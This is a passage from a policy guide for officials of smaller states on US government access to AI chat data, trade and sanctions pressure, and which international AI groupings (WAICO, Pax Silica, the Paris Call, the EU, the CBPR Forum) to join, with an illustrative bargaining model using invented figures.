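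But he also listed the EU's GDPR among the burdensome rules, and the GDPR lets data leave under certain conditions. In the OECD and WTO model discussed earlier, transfers with safeguards produced the largest economic gain of any option, so the economic argument against banning transfers does not apply to setting conditions on them. Bert Hubert, a Dutch cloud expert and former member of the board that regulates his country's intelligence services, told Reuters that the previous administration tried to woo European customers, whereas this one demands that Europeans ignore their own privacy rules.

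The cable of 23 November, which had the 19 December deadline, defends the CLOUD Act itself. Rubio wrote that governments increasingly cite the Act to justify policies that disadvantage or exclude American providers. He named France's SecNumCloud standard and the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, and took recent debates in Malaysia as a sign that the concern was spreading beyond Europe. He wanted diplomats to act early because binding rules, certification schemes and public tenders are harder to undo later.

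According to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026), diplomats are to argue that American law has safeguards, including Justice Department oversight and judicial review; that many other countries have similar rules on data held abroad; and that the CLOUD Act should not be equated with China's laws, which compel companies to hand over data without due process or a right of appeal.

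The official should be ready to concede some points. The Ontario order to OVHcloud shows that other countries also demand data across borders, and the US warrant requirement for chats is a real difference from China. But subpoenas and Section 702 involve much less oversight, and a foreign user or government can't file the CLOUD Act's motion to quash. The US government also treats foreign control as a risk when it is the customer. It barred China Mobile from operating in the United States on security grounds.

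A French official told Reuters that SecNumCloud is meant to stop foreign authorities from using their own laws to get European data without going through European legal procedures. The European Commission described its proposal to Reuters as a balance between technological sovereignty and openness to like-minded partners, according to the Thai business news site Bangkokbiznews (2026). Neither seems eager to back down, although the EU's proposal is far from becoming law, and Ardent reports that the Council hopes for adoption at the end of 2027.

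The American embassy may visit the ministry before 19 December, especially if it has heard about a purchasing rule based on who can retrieve the data. The ministry should ask which words in the draft the embassy objects to. If the rule applies to suppliers of every nationality, and an American company could meet it by giving up access to the data, the ministry has a good answer to a charge of discrimination.

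### The trade report and the new trade agreements

A 1984 law requires the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, to publish a yearly report on foreign trade barriers. The 2026 edition contains the complaint about Bolivia's storage decrees described in the step on localisation. An entry carries no penalty, but a country can learn from it what Washington is likely to raise in the next negotiation. The US government can also open an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows it to impose tariffs in response to foreign practices it finds unreasonable or discriminatory.

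The foreign rules that the United States lists as trade barriers depend partly on who is president. In 2024 the Biden administration left many earlier complaints about digital rules out of its annual report on trade barriers, on the grounds that governments have a right to regulate in the public interest. Technology companies objected that this left them without support abroad. Companies submit many of the complaints, so a short entry on a smaller state may well stem from one supplier losing a contract.

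The complaints have more force as clauses in a trade agreement. Since 2025 the United States has offered several countries lower tariffs in return for commitments that include digital trade. The US government argues that American companies should not lose business to discriminatory rules in countries that sell freely to Americans. Critics reply that countries signed under the threat of tariffs, and that their parliaments and data protection authorities had little say in what they gave up.

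| Partner | Digital commitment | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Recognise the United States as protecting personal data adequately | Joint statement, July 2025 |
| Malaysia | No digital services tax that discriminates against US companies; consult Washington before some digital trade agreements with others | Agreement signed in October 2025 |
| Argentina | Recognise the United States as adequate for data transfers | Joint statement, November 2025 |

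The adequacy clauses matter most for chats. An adequacy decision is supposed to follow a study of the other country's law. These clauses make it part of a tariff bargain, so a regulator that later finds American protection too weak would have to contradict its own government. Malaysia's duty to consult covers agreements that would jeopardise essential American interests, so it could complicate joint action with its neighbours, discussed next.

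These documents also differ in legal force. A joint statement records what two governments intend and is normally not binding. The Malaysian agreement takes effect only after both sides notify each other that they have completed their domestic procedures. The US Congress did not vote on these deals, so a later president could drop them without its approval.

Then in February 2026 the US Supreme Court held that the emergency powers law behind many of the tariffs did not authorise them. That removed much of what partners had gained in return for their concessions, although the administration can still use other tariff laws. An official who finds such a clause in the country's own papers should ask the foreign ministry whether the government has signed the agreement, whether it is in force, and what privacy exceptions it contains, if any. A clause that is not in force is no reason to withdraw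 a bill, but the trade negotiators should know about the bill.

### When the home government cuts off the service

The provider's home government, like the smaller state, can threaten to end the service, and it can carry out that threat without the provider's agreement.

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American sanctions generally forbid US companies to provide services to sanctioned people. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft said it had never suspended services to the court as a whole, but acknowledged a process that ended with the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software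 with a German open-source product.

Both accounts can be true, because the sanctions covered one person and only that person lost the service. This is not much comfort, since sanctions on the court itself would have forced Microsoft to choose between serving its customer and obeying American law. No foreign order for data was involved, and storing the court's email in Europe would not have prevented the loss of service.

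Access to AI models has already been interrupted more broadly. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred people living outside the United States from Anthropic's most advanced models, Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds, and Anthropic abruptly suspended the models worldwide. The government lifted the ban later that month. Reuters' *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of US tech* (2026) describes another cable, dated 16 July, in which Rubio told diplomats to reject talk of a "kill switch". According to the cable, "There is no government 'magic button,'" and a narrow pause or a 30-day testing period before release does not amount to one.

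The security concern was serious, since these models can greatly speed up complex hacking. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Reuters that he sympathised with it but thought the cable would be a hard sell after the administration had used tariffs and sanctions against friends as well as rivals. The European lawmaker Christophe Grudler concluded from the episode that the United States has a real kill switch and is willing to use it. A hospital that had built its referrals around one of those models would have been affected in much the same way by a ban or a pause.

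### Why hubs give one state so much power

In their 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence*, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman argue that global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs because each new user gains by joining where the others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub, and agencies able to use that authority, can watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out of it, which they call the chokepoint effect.

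One of their main examples is SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get data from SWIFT's operating centre in Virginia. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Though based in Belgium, it had servers in the United States and needed to stay on good terms with Washington.

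AI services fit both halves of Farrell and Newman's theory, surveillance and exclusion. A Section 702 directive to a chatbot provider lets American agencies monitor users, while the June ban and the sanctions on Khan cut people off. The theory also explains why most states cannot respond in kind. Paraguay, for example, has no hub that OpenAI depends on.

Under the theory, this power may also have a limit, because using a hub against people gives them a reason to build another. Asian technology executives promoted their own AI models after the June ban. According to Reuters, big banks in Europe and Asia plan to spend more on bringing their data back from American clouds or relying on them less. Replacing SWIFT would take thousands of banks acting together, but a hospital can replace a chatbot with an open-weight model by itself, with some loss of quality. The chips that run these models are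 much harder to replace, and the leading designs are American.

A local model is useful for bargaining as well as for protecting data. A ministry that can move its staff to its own system within a week can refuse a bad contract, and an interruption of the provider's service would harm it less.

### Preparing a demand

The official can test the minister's list before any of it goes to San Francisco.

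1. Strike out anything that American law forbids the provider to do.
2. For each remaining demand, look for another customer or country that already gets it. The company then knows the cost, and the precedent exists.
3. Find out what the government could really do if the company refused. It might block the service, bar officials from using it or give a public contract to someone else. Ask the lawyers which law allows it.
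4. Ask the trade and foreign ministries what Washington could do in return, and which talks are open.
5. Write privately, with a date for an answer and a way of checking the result.

A smaller state should keep its demand that OpenAI publish the number of police referrals by country, which the company could do cheaply and lawfully. It should also keep asking for prompt notice when a court suspends deletion, unless the court has forbidden that notice. It should ask OpenAI to treat its residents' deleted chats as it treats European ones, though the decision will rest partly with the judge and whoever is suing OpenAI. It should drop the demand that OpenAI promise to refuse American warrants, because the company could not lawfully keep that promise.

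The fourth question matters especially to this ministry because it is about to negotiate drug prices with Washington. The Americans could object to the AI demands in the same talks and ask for higher drug prices in return for dropping their objections. The minister should decide beforehand whether the drugs or the AI demands matter more, and it will almost certainly be the drugs. A request for figures is unlikely to cause trouble, but a threat to block ChatGPT could wait until the talks are over.

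If the company agrees, the ministry should test the result itself, as the Reuters reporters did with Grok, and repeat the test after a few months. Until then it should keep the threat of a block available, since a government that has just announced a success will find it awkward to reimpose one.

The bargaining is going badly if OpenAI's reply offers only what its public policies already promise, or if the US embassy answers a letter sent to the company. It is also going badly if the ministry lets a deadline pass without carrying out its threat. The company will take the next deadline less seriously, and the ministry would have done better not to set one.

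## Choosing which countries to act with

OpenAI can refuse most demands from a country with a million users because it earns little there. Such a country may therefore want to act with its neighbours or join one of the international groups formed around AI. A provider may have more reason to comply when several countries act together, but no existing group protects its members' chats from American orders, so officials have to find out what each group does offer.

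### Ten states with one rule

Suppose ten countries, each with a million weekly users who bring in $2 of profit apiece per year, adopt identical rules for chatbots. A provider must delete a chat within 30 days of the user's request unless a court forbids it, open one office in the region to handle complaints, and publish a yearly count of legal orders for each country. American law allows providers to do all three.

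Writing the terms, changing the software and opening the office would cost the provider $3 million. If every country has the same rules, adapting these arrangements for each additional country would cost $0.2 million. Setting this precedent would cost $5 million, because other regions would ask for the same. These figures are invented, like those in the previous step.

| Illustrative yearly figures | One state | Ten states, ten different rules | Ten states, one rule |
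|---|---|---|---|
| First version | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Versions for the other nine | – | $27 million | $1.8 million |
| Cost of the precedent | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| **Total cost of complying** | $8 million | $35 million | $9.8 million |
| Profit lost if blocked | $2 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Likely result | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |

The market at stake is the same in the last two columns, but the provider gives in only when the countries' rules match, because it then pays most of the cost of complying once rather than separately for each country.

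It will also consider how likely the ten governments are to carry out their threat. If *n* is the number of states and *p* the chance that they block the service, the provider complies when, in millions of dollars:

*3 + 0.2 × (n − 1) + 5 < 2 × n × p*

If the provider is certain of a block, five states are enough. If it thinks the chance of a block is three in four, the group needs seven states, and if it thinks the chance is one in two, the group needs all ten.

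The ten states would still fail if they demanded that the provider store and process all chats locally. In the previous step, this cost the provider $50 million, including the cost of setting a precedent. Even if the states accepted a single data centre for the whole region, they could threaten only $20 million of its profit. They would need more than 25 million users between them to threaten more than $50 million.

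### Why such groups break

At one in two, the provider can defeat the group by getting just one member to leave. It could offer an education ministry free licences and training worth $1 million, which is far cheaper than complying. The ministry would get the licences now and lose little, because the group might have failed anyway.

The provider's home government can make side deals too. Indonesia, Malaysia and Argentina each made digital commitments to Washington separately, and Malaysia's duty to consult the United States could delay a shared rule with its neighbours. A larger group also has more exports for Washington to tax. If a new tariff costs each of the ten states $25 million a year, as in the earlier example, together they lose $250 million, while they can threaten only $20 million of the provider's profit. The group may have more leverage than OpenAI, but not more than the United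 States. Even the EU, with about 450 million people, has no executive agreement with Washington.

Members also fear different governments. One may worry about American intelligence agencies and another about Chinese hackers, while a third wants more chats for its own police. Even EU states disagree. Participants in the DFRLab workshops said France wanted the EU to give foreign legal orders more weight than other member states did when scoring the risks of a cloud service. A looser group would probably compromise on a rule with a wide exception for domestic police, which would leave patients less protected from their own state.

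Enforcement is the last weakness. The EU can fine a company across the whole Union, but ten separate states need ten regulators to act, and some may have no power to block a service. A group can make its threat more believable by agreeing on the penalty in advance. For example, a joint office could rule on breaches, and every member would suspend public contracts with the provider 60 days after a ruling against it, unless most members voted not to. Suspending contracts hurts the provider less than blocking its service, but governments are more likely to do it because it needs no blocking system and doesn't affect the public's accounts.

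The ten states could also buy together. Yew and colleagues say the small states' AI playbook favours pooling demand and talent. Under the assumptions in the step on choosing AI services, ten health ministries would together spend about $760,000 a year on a bought model. Four shared servers and two engineers would cost about $450,000, if they can handle the load.

But the chats would then be on servers in one member state, and its courts could order the operator to hand over patients' records from the other nine. The members would first need a treaty, like Estonia's with Luxembourg, that bars the host state's authorities from the servers.

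### The European Union's partners

The EU offers two kinds of recognition, and both come with conditions on government access to data.

Uruguay, with about 3.5 million people, has had an EU adequacy decision since 2012, and Andorra and the Faroe Islands also have them. The GDPR requires the Commission to examine a country's privacy law, its regulator, and how its own authorities can get personal data. An applicant therefore has to limit its own police and intelligence services.

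The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would add a partner status for cloud companies from approved countries, which is the route to level 3 mentioned in the step on choosing AI services. According to Propp, an approved country must not force providers to give its government non-personal data protected by the EU's Data Act, or to cut off or degrade a service, including through sanctions. He thinks the ban on forced cut-offs could keep American companies out even though the United States has an adequacy decision. A smaller state that imposes few sanctions could meet that condition more easily.

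The EU does not fully meet these standards itself. Propp lists Belgium, Denmark, France, Ireland and Spain among the member states that can compel companies to produce evidence held abroad. At least once, EU sanctions have also led an American cloud company to suspend a customer outside the Union.

Neither status would stop an American warrant for a nurse's chats, but both would help indirectly. Ten states with a law like the GDPR and a regulator that fines companies would have a better argument for the exemption that Europeans got in the New York Times case, though Brazilians did not get it despite their country's privacy law.

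### Groups led by the United States

The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum certifies companies so that they can show customers in other countries that they handle personal data properly. Its founders include the United States, Canada, Mexico, Australia and Japan, according to *US orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (Satter and Alper, 2026).

Small jurisdictions can join the Global CBPR Forum. The forum's *The Forum welcomes Mauritius, the Dubai International Financial Centre and Bermuda* announced all three as associates, a status below full membership. Peru's trade ministry hosted the forum's spring workshop with the US State Department in March 2026, and officials from eighteen jurisdictions attended. A full member needs domestic law that fits the forum's framework and a privacy authority that cooperates with those of other members. It must also use an approved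 body to certify companies, or explain how it will arrange certification.

To be certified, a company must state whether it has a procedure for answering subpoenas and warrants. The certification doesn't limit what a government can demand, so OpenAI could be certified and still hand over a nurse's chats.

Pax Silica, an alliance that the United States launched in December 2025, covers the supply chain for AI, from minerals to chips and data centres. Prokerala's *AI security* (2026) reports that by June 2026 it had 24 members and 35 countries had signed its statement on AI. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, described it as flexible and focused on projects, such as an AI logistics platform in Panama, supported by $50 million of foreign assistance, and an economic security zone in the Philippines.

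In November ten countries signed Pax Silica's San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reports that they agreed to protect the goods, software and know-how behind advanced AI, along with ports, energy supplies, communications networks and the digital platforms that run them. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) links the declaration to competition with China.

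None of these commitments concerns government access to user data. A country with a port or useful minerals could still get investment from the alliance. Before accepting a platform like Panama's, the country should ask who will run it, because an American operator would have to hand over shipping records under an American order.

The same applies to the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the US government can support them with loans and diplomacy. The order places no limit on American demands for the buyers' data. A package with a data centre in the ministry's capital would give the country computing power it could not otherwise afford. But if an American company ran the centre, the ministry's chats would be as exposed there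 as in the regional cloud.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China's AI diplomacy used to focus on infrastructure and technical standards. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes a turn towards remaking the norms and institutions that govern AI. The main result so far is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. By November it had 38 founding members, and China was the first to ratify, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

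*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, names 37 countries.

| Region | Members |
|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | Brunei, Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo, Zambia |
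| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Dominica, Nicaragua, Venezuela |
| Europe | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

WAICO offers training, joint research, help with open-source AI and a service that matches countries' needs with suppliers. Any state can apply, and the organisation deals only with civilian AI. Members pay yearly contributions on a scale based on the one used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. They can leave with at least a year's notice.

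The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so the international lawyer Magliveras (2026) warns that the organisation could start work as little more than a bilateral arrangement. Its council decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. With 38 members, the quorum is 26, and if only 26 attend and all vote, 18 can decide. (Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough with 29 members, but two-thirds of the 20-member quorum rounds up to 14.) China has one vote like every other member, but it is also the founder and host, and most other members have limited technical capacity.

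None of WAICO's listed functions concerns government access to user data. Membership would not bar Chinese authorities from seeking a member's data, and Chinese companies would still have to answer the authorities' demands. If the matching service led the ministry to a Chinese cloud company, the official would have to trace the companies involved, as with any other supplier.

*China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance*, a collection of expert views from the Central European institute CEIAS, describes China's bid for leadership as more aspirational than effective so far. That seems fair for an organisation less than six months old. A smaller state could wait a year to see which projects reach members before applying to join.

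### Regional blocs

The African Union has come closest to a common privacy rule. Its Malabo Convention, in force since 2023, generally bars companies from sending personal data to countries outside the Union that do not protect it adequately. It binds only the states that have ratified it, fewer than half of the Union's 55 members. Like other conditions on transfers, it offers little protection against an American warrant. The Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and an African declaration on AI calls for shared computing infrastructure. A shared data centre would protect data from foreign orders better than either document if an African company ran it.

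ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, announced in October 2025 that it had largely finished negotiating a Digital Economy Framework Agreement. Its outline for the talks listed nine subjects, including data flows, digital payments, cybersecurity and cooperation on AI, but not foreign legal orders. The agreement should make it easier to trade digital services and send personal data within the region.

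Latin American governments have cooperated mostly through declarations. They agreed on principles for ethical AI in Santiago in 2023 and have met regularly since, but no regional treaty covers AI or foreign demands for chat data. The more practical effort is Latam-GPT, an open model that Chile's national AI centre developed with institutions across the region. A hospital could run such a model on its own servers, although its quality would need testing against the Chinese alternatives.

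### Middle powers and the Paris Call

Some participants in the DFRLab workshops hoped that countries such as Canada, Britain, Australia and Singapore would build digital infrastructure together and depend less on the United States. One compared this to joint weapons programmes, in which allies share the cost of something none could afford alone. Another expected only small changes, with American companies still dominant. Building infrastructure together suits countries with money to invest, and a smaller state would probably join as a customer.

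The newest grouping with prominent middle powers is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026. The first announcements named Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) notes that other states can still sign.

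*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed it.

The signatories promise common methods for testing powerful models, a public store of test results, alerts about serious incidents and safe channels for whistleblowers. The companies also commit to being able to shut down their models. For Sierra Leone, the test results may be most useful, because few small governments can test a leading model themselves. The declaration sets no deadlines or shared limits on risk.

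The agreement contains no rule on government access to user data. Its promise to share information about cyber incidents could increase disclosure, since an incident report may identify the user whose chats triggered the alert. A state that signs could ask the group to agree to leave names out of these reports unless a court orders otherwise. The companies involved already remove identifying details in lawsuits, so this would be a modest request.

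### The United Nations

The UN has two new bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who report on the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments that every member state can join, and it held its first session in July 2026. Neither body can make binding rules, and neither has a rule on government access to data. Magliveras thinks the wider UN effort has produced little of substance and no discussion of a treaty.

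The Panel is still useful for judging countries' loyalties, because the General Assembly voted on its members in February 2026. The vote was 117 to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Most US allies voted in favour.

A smaller state can use the Dialogue to raise the subject of foreign orders at little expense. It could propose that governments publish how many orders they send to AI providers abroad, which would fill one of the gaps in the companies' reports. Large states may well ignore the proposal, but others could adopt it without waiting for them.

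### What the groups do about government access

| Group | Members | What it asks | What it offers | Rule on government access to user data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU adequacy decisions | Andorra, Japan, Uruguay and others | Privacy law close to the GDPR | Free flow of personal data from the EU | Limits on the partner's own authorities |
| EU cloud partner status | None yet | Adequacy, no forced access to protected non-personal data and no forced cut-offs | Access to sensitive public contracts | Limits on the partner's own authorities |
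| Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules Forum | US, Canada, Japan and others | Compatible law and a privacy authority | Certificates for companies | Only a company procedure for answering orders |
| Pax Silica | 24 in June 2026 | Protection of AI supply chains | Investment projects | None |
| American AI Exports Program | Individual buyers | Purchase of American technology | Chips, models and loans | None |
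| WAICO | 38 | Yearly contributions | Training and suppliers | None |
| Malabo Convention | African states that ratify | A privacy law and regulator | Common rules on data leaving the region | None on foreign orders |
| ASEAN digital agreement | ASEAN members, once in force | Common digital trade rules | Easier trade in the region | None in the outline |
| Latin American declarations | Most of the region | Shared principles | Cooperation on policy | None |
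| Paris Call | Nine states, nine or ten companies | Model safety measures | Test results and alerts | None |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Open to every UN member through the Dialogue | Nothing | Evidence and a hearing | None |

The few rules in the last column apply either to a country's own demands or to the company that answers them. None of them restricts what an American court can order OpenAI to produce about a foreigner.

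The closest thing to a general rule is a 2022 declaration by OECD members and the EU on government access to personal data held by companies. They accepted that such access needs a legal basis, a legitimate aim, prior approval, independent oversight and some form of redress. Countries outside the OECD can join too. The declaration is not binding and covers only governments' existing practices. Still, a ministry can quote it in a letter to Washington about a particular order, and an American diplomat would find it awkward to dismiss because the United States accepted it.

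### Whether dependence decides who joins what

Some of the evidence is consistent with countries that rely on American AI joining American groups, and countries with Chinese suppliers joining WAICO. None of the ten countries that signed the San Francisco Declaration is among WAICO's 37 named members. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in five of those members, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran and Russia. Richardson and colleagues counted data centres by operator and found a Chinese presence in Ghana, Senegal and Zambia, two of which joined WAICO.

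Most countries use American chatbots, so using them cannot by itself explain why countries choose different groups. Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and South Africa use ChatGPT and belong to WAICO. India also has many ChatGPT users and stayed out, although several of its partners in BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, joined (The Week, *The geopolitics of AI*, 2026). At the UN, 117 countries voted for a panel that the United States opposed, and nearly all of them depend on American technology.

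Europe shows that countries can depend on American suppliers for years without being willing to favour alternatives. According to Propp, three American companies have more than 70% of Europe's cloud market. Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark were already dependent during the years they resisted French plans to favour European suppliers. By 2026 most of the former sceptics in northern Europe had come round, because they trusted Washington less after the sanctions on the International Criminal Court and the demands for Greenland. The Dutch government recently blocked an American takeover of the company that runs the national digital identity system, citing the CLOUD Act.

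Dependence therefore seems to determine what a government worries about, while its relations with Washington and Beijing seem to have more influence on which groups it joins. The membership lists are a small sample, though, and rich allies of the United States differ from poorer countries in many ways besides their suppliers. A fairer test would compare each country's share of American-run computing with its memberships, among countries with similar incomes and military ties.

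Neighbours with the same suppliers may still not make good partners. Paraguay and Brazil both depend on American providers, but Brazil joined WAICO and Paraguay voted with the United States. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members are in WAICO, while Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration. Before proposing a shared rule, the official should check how each neighbour voted and what it has signed.

### One group or several

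Joining one group fully has some advantages. A ministry with two people working on AI policy cannot follow ten sets of meetings, and a state that attends every meeting has more say than one that sends an ambassador once a year. Close alignment with the EU also brings a right to the free transfer of personal data, whereas most of the other groups offer projects or discussion.

But governments that can choose usually join several. Japan has an EU adequacy decision, belongs to the privacy rules forum and signed both the San Francisco Declaration and the Paris Call. It had to make some adjustments because the EU does not accept the forum's certificates as enough protection when Europeans' data moves from Japan to a third country. Brazil has an EU adequacy decision and joined WAICO. Serbia is a candidate for EU membership and a founding member of WAICO. Malaysia and Indonesia joined WAICO after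 making digital commitments to Washington.

Joining several groups also protects a state if one collapses or starts to make political demands. Pairing WAICO with Pax Silica may be the exception, since the two centre on rival powers. A country could try to join both, but no signatory of the San Francisco Declaration has tried.

The ministry would make the best use of its limited staff by working on a privacy law close to the GDPR, with an independent regulator. The law would count towards EU adequacy, could be adapted for the privacy rules forum, and could be copied by the neighbours as their shared rule. It would also protect patients at home whether or not any group recognised it. The country can sign the Paris Call and attend the UN Dialogue with little effort.

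It should consider WAICO and Pax Silica as offers of investment and ask each for a written project, the name of the company that would run it and the terms for leaving. It has good reason to wait until the drug-price talks with Washington are over before applying to WAICO.

The regional effort should start small. Chile, New Zealand and Singapore signed a digital economy agreement in 2020, and South Korea joined later, so a group can begin with fewer than ten members. Three neighbours could agree on identical wording for the deletion rule and the yearly counts, then invite others. In the example above, a provider could refuse three countries but would start to concede once there were five.

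The official should record each member's commitments and check them twice a year. The regional group is failing if it has no common text after a year, if the provider answers the group's letters one country at a time, or if a member accepts free licences and stops attending. A larger group is not worth its fee if the ministry's staff travel to every meeting but no project, test result or change in a provider's terms has reached the clinics.
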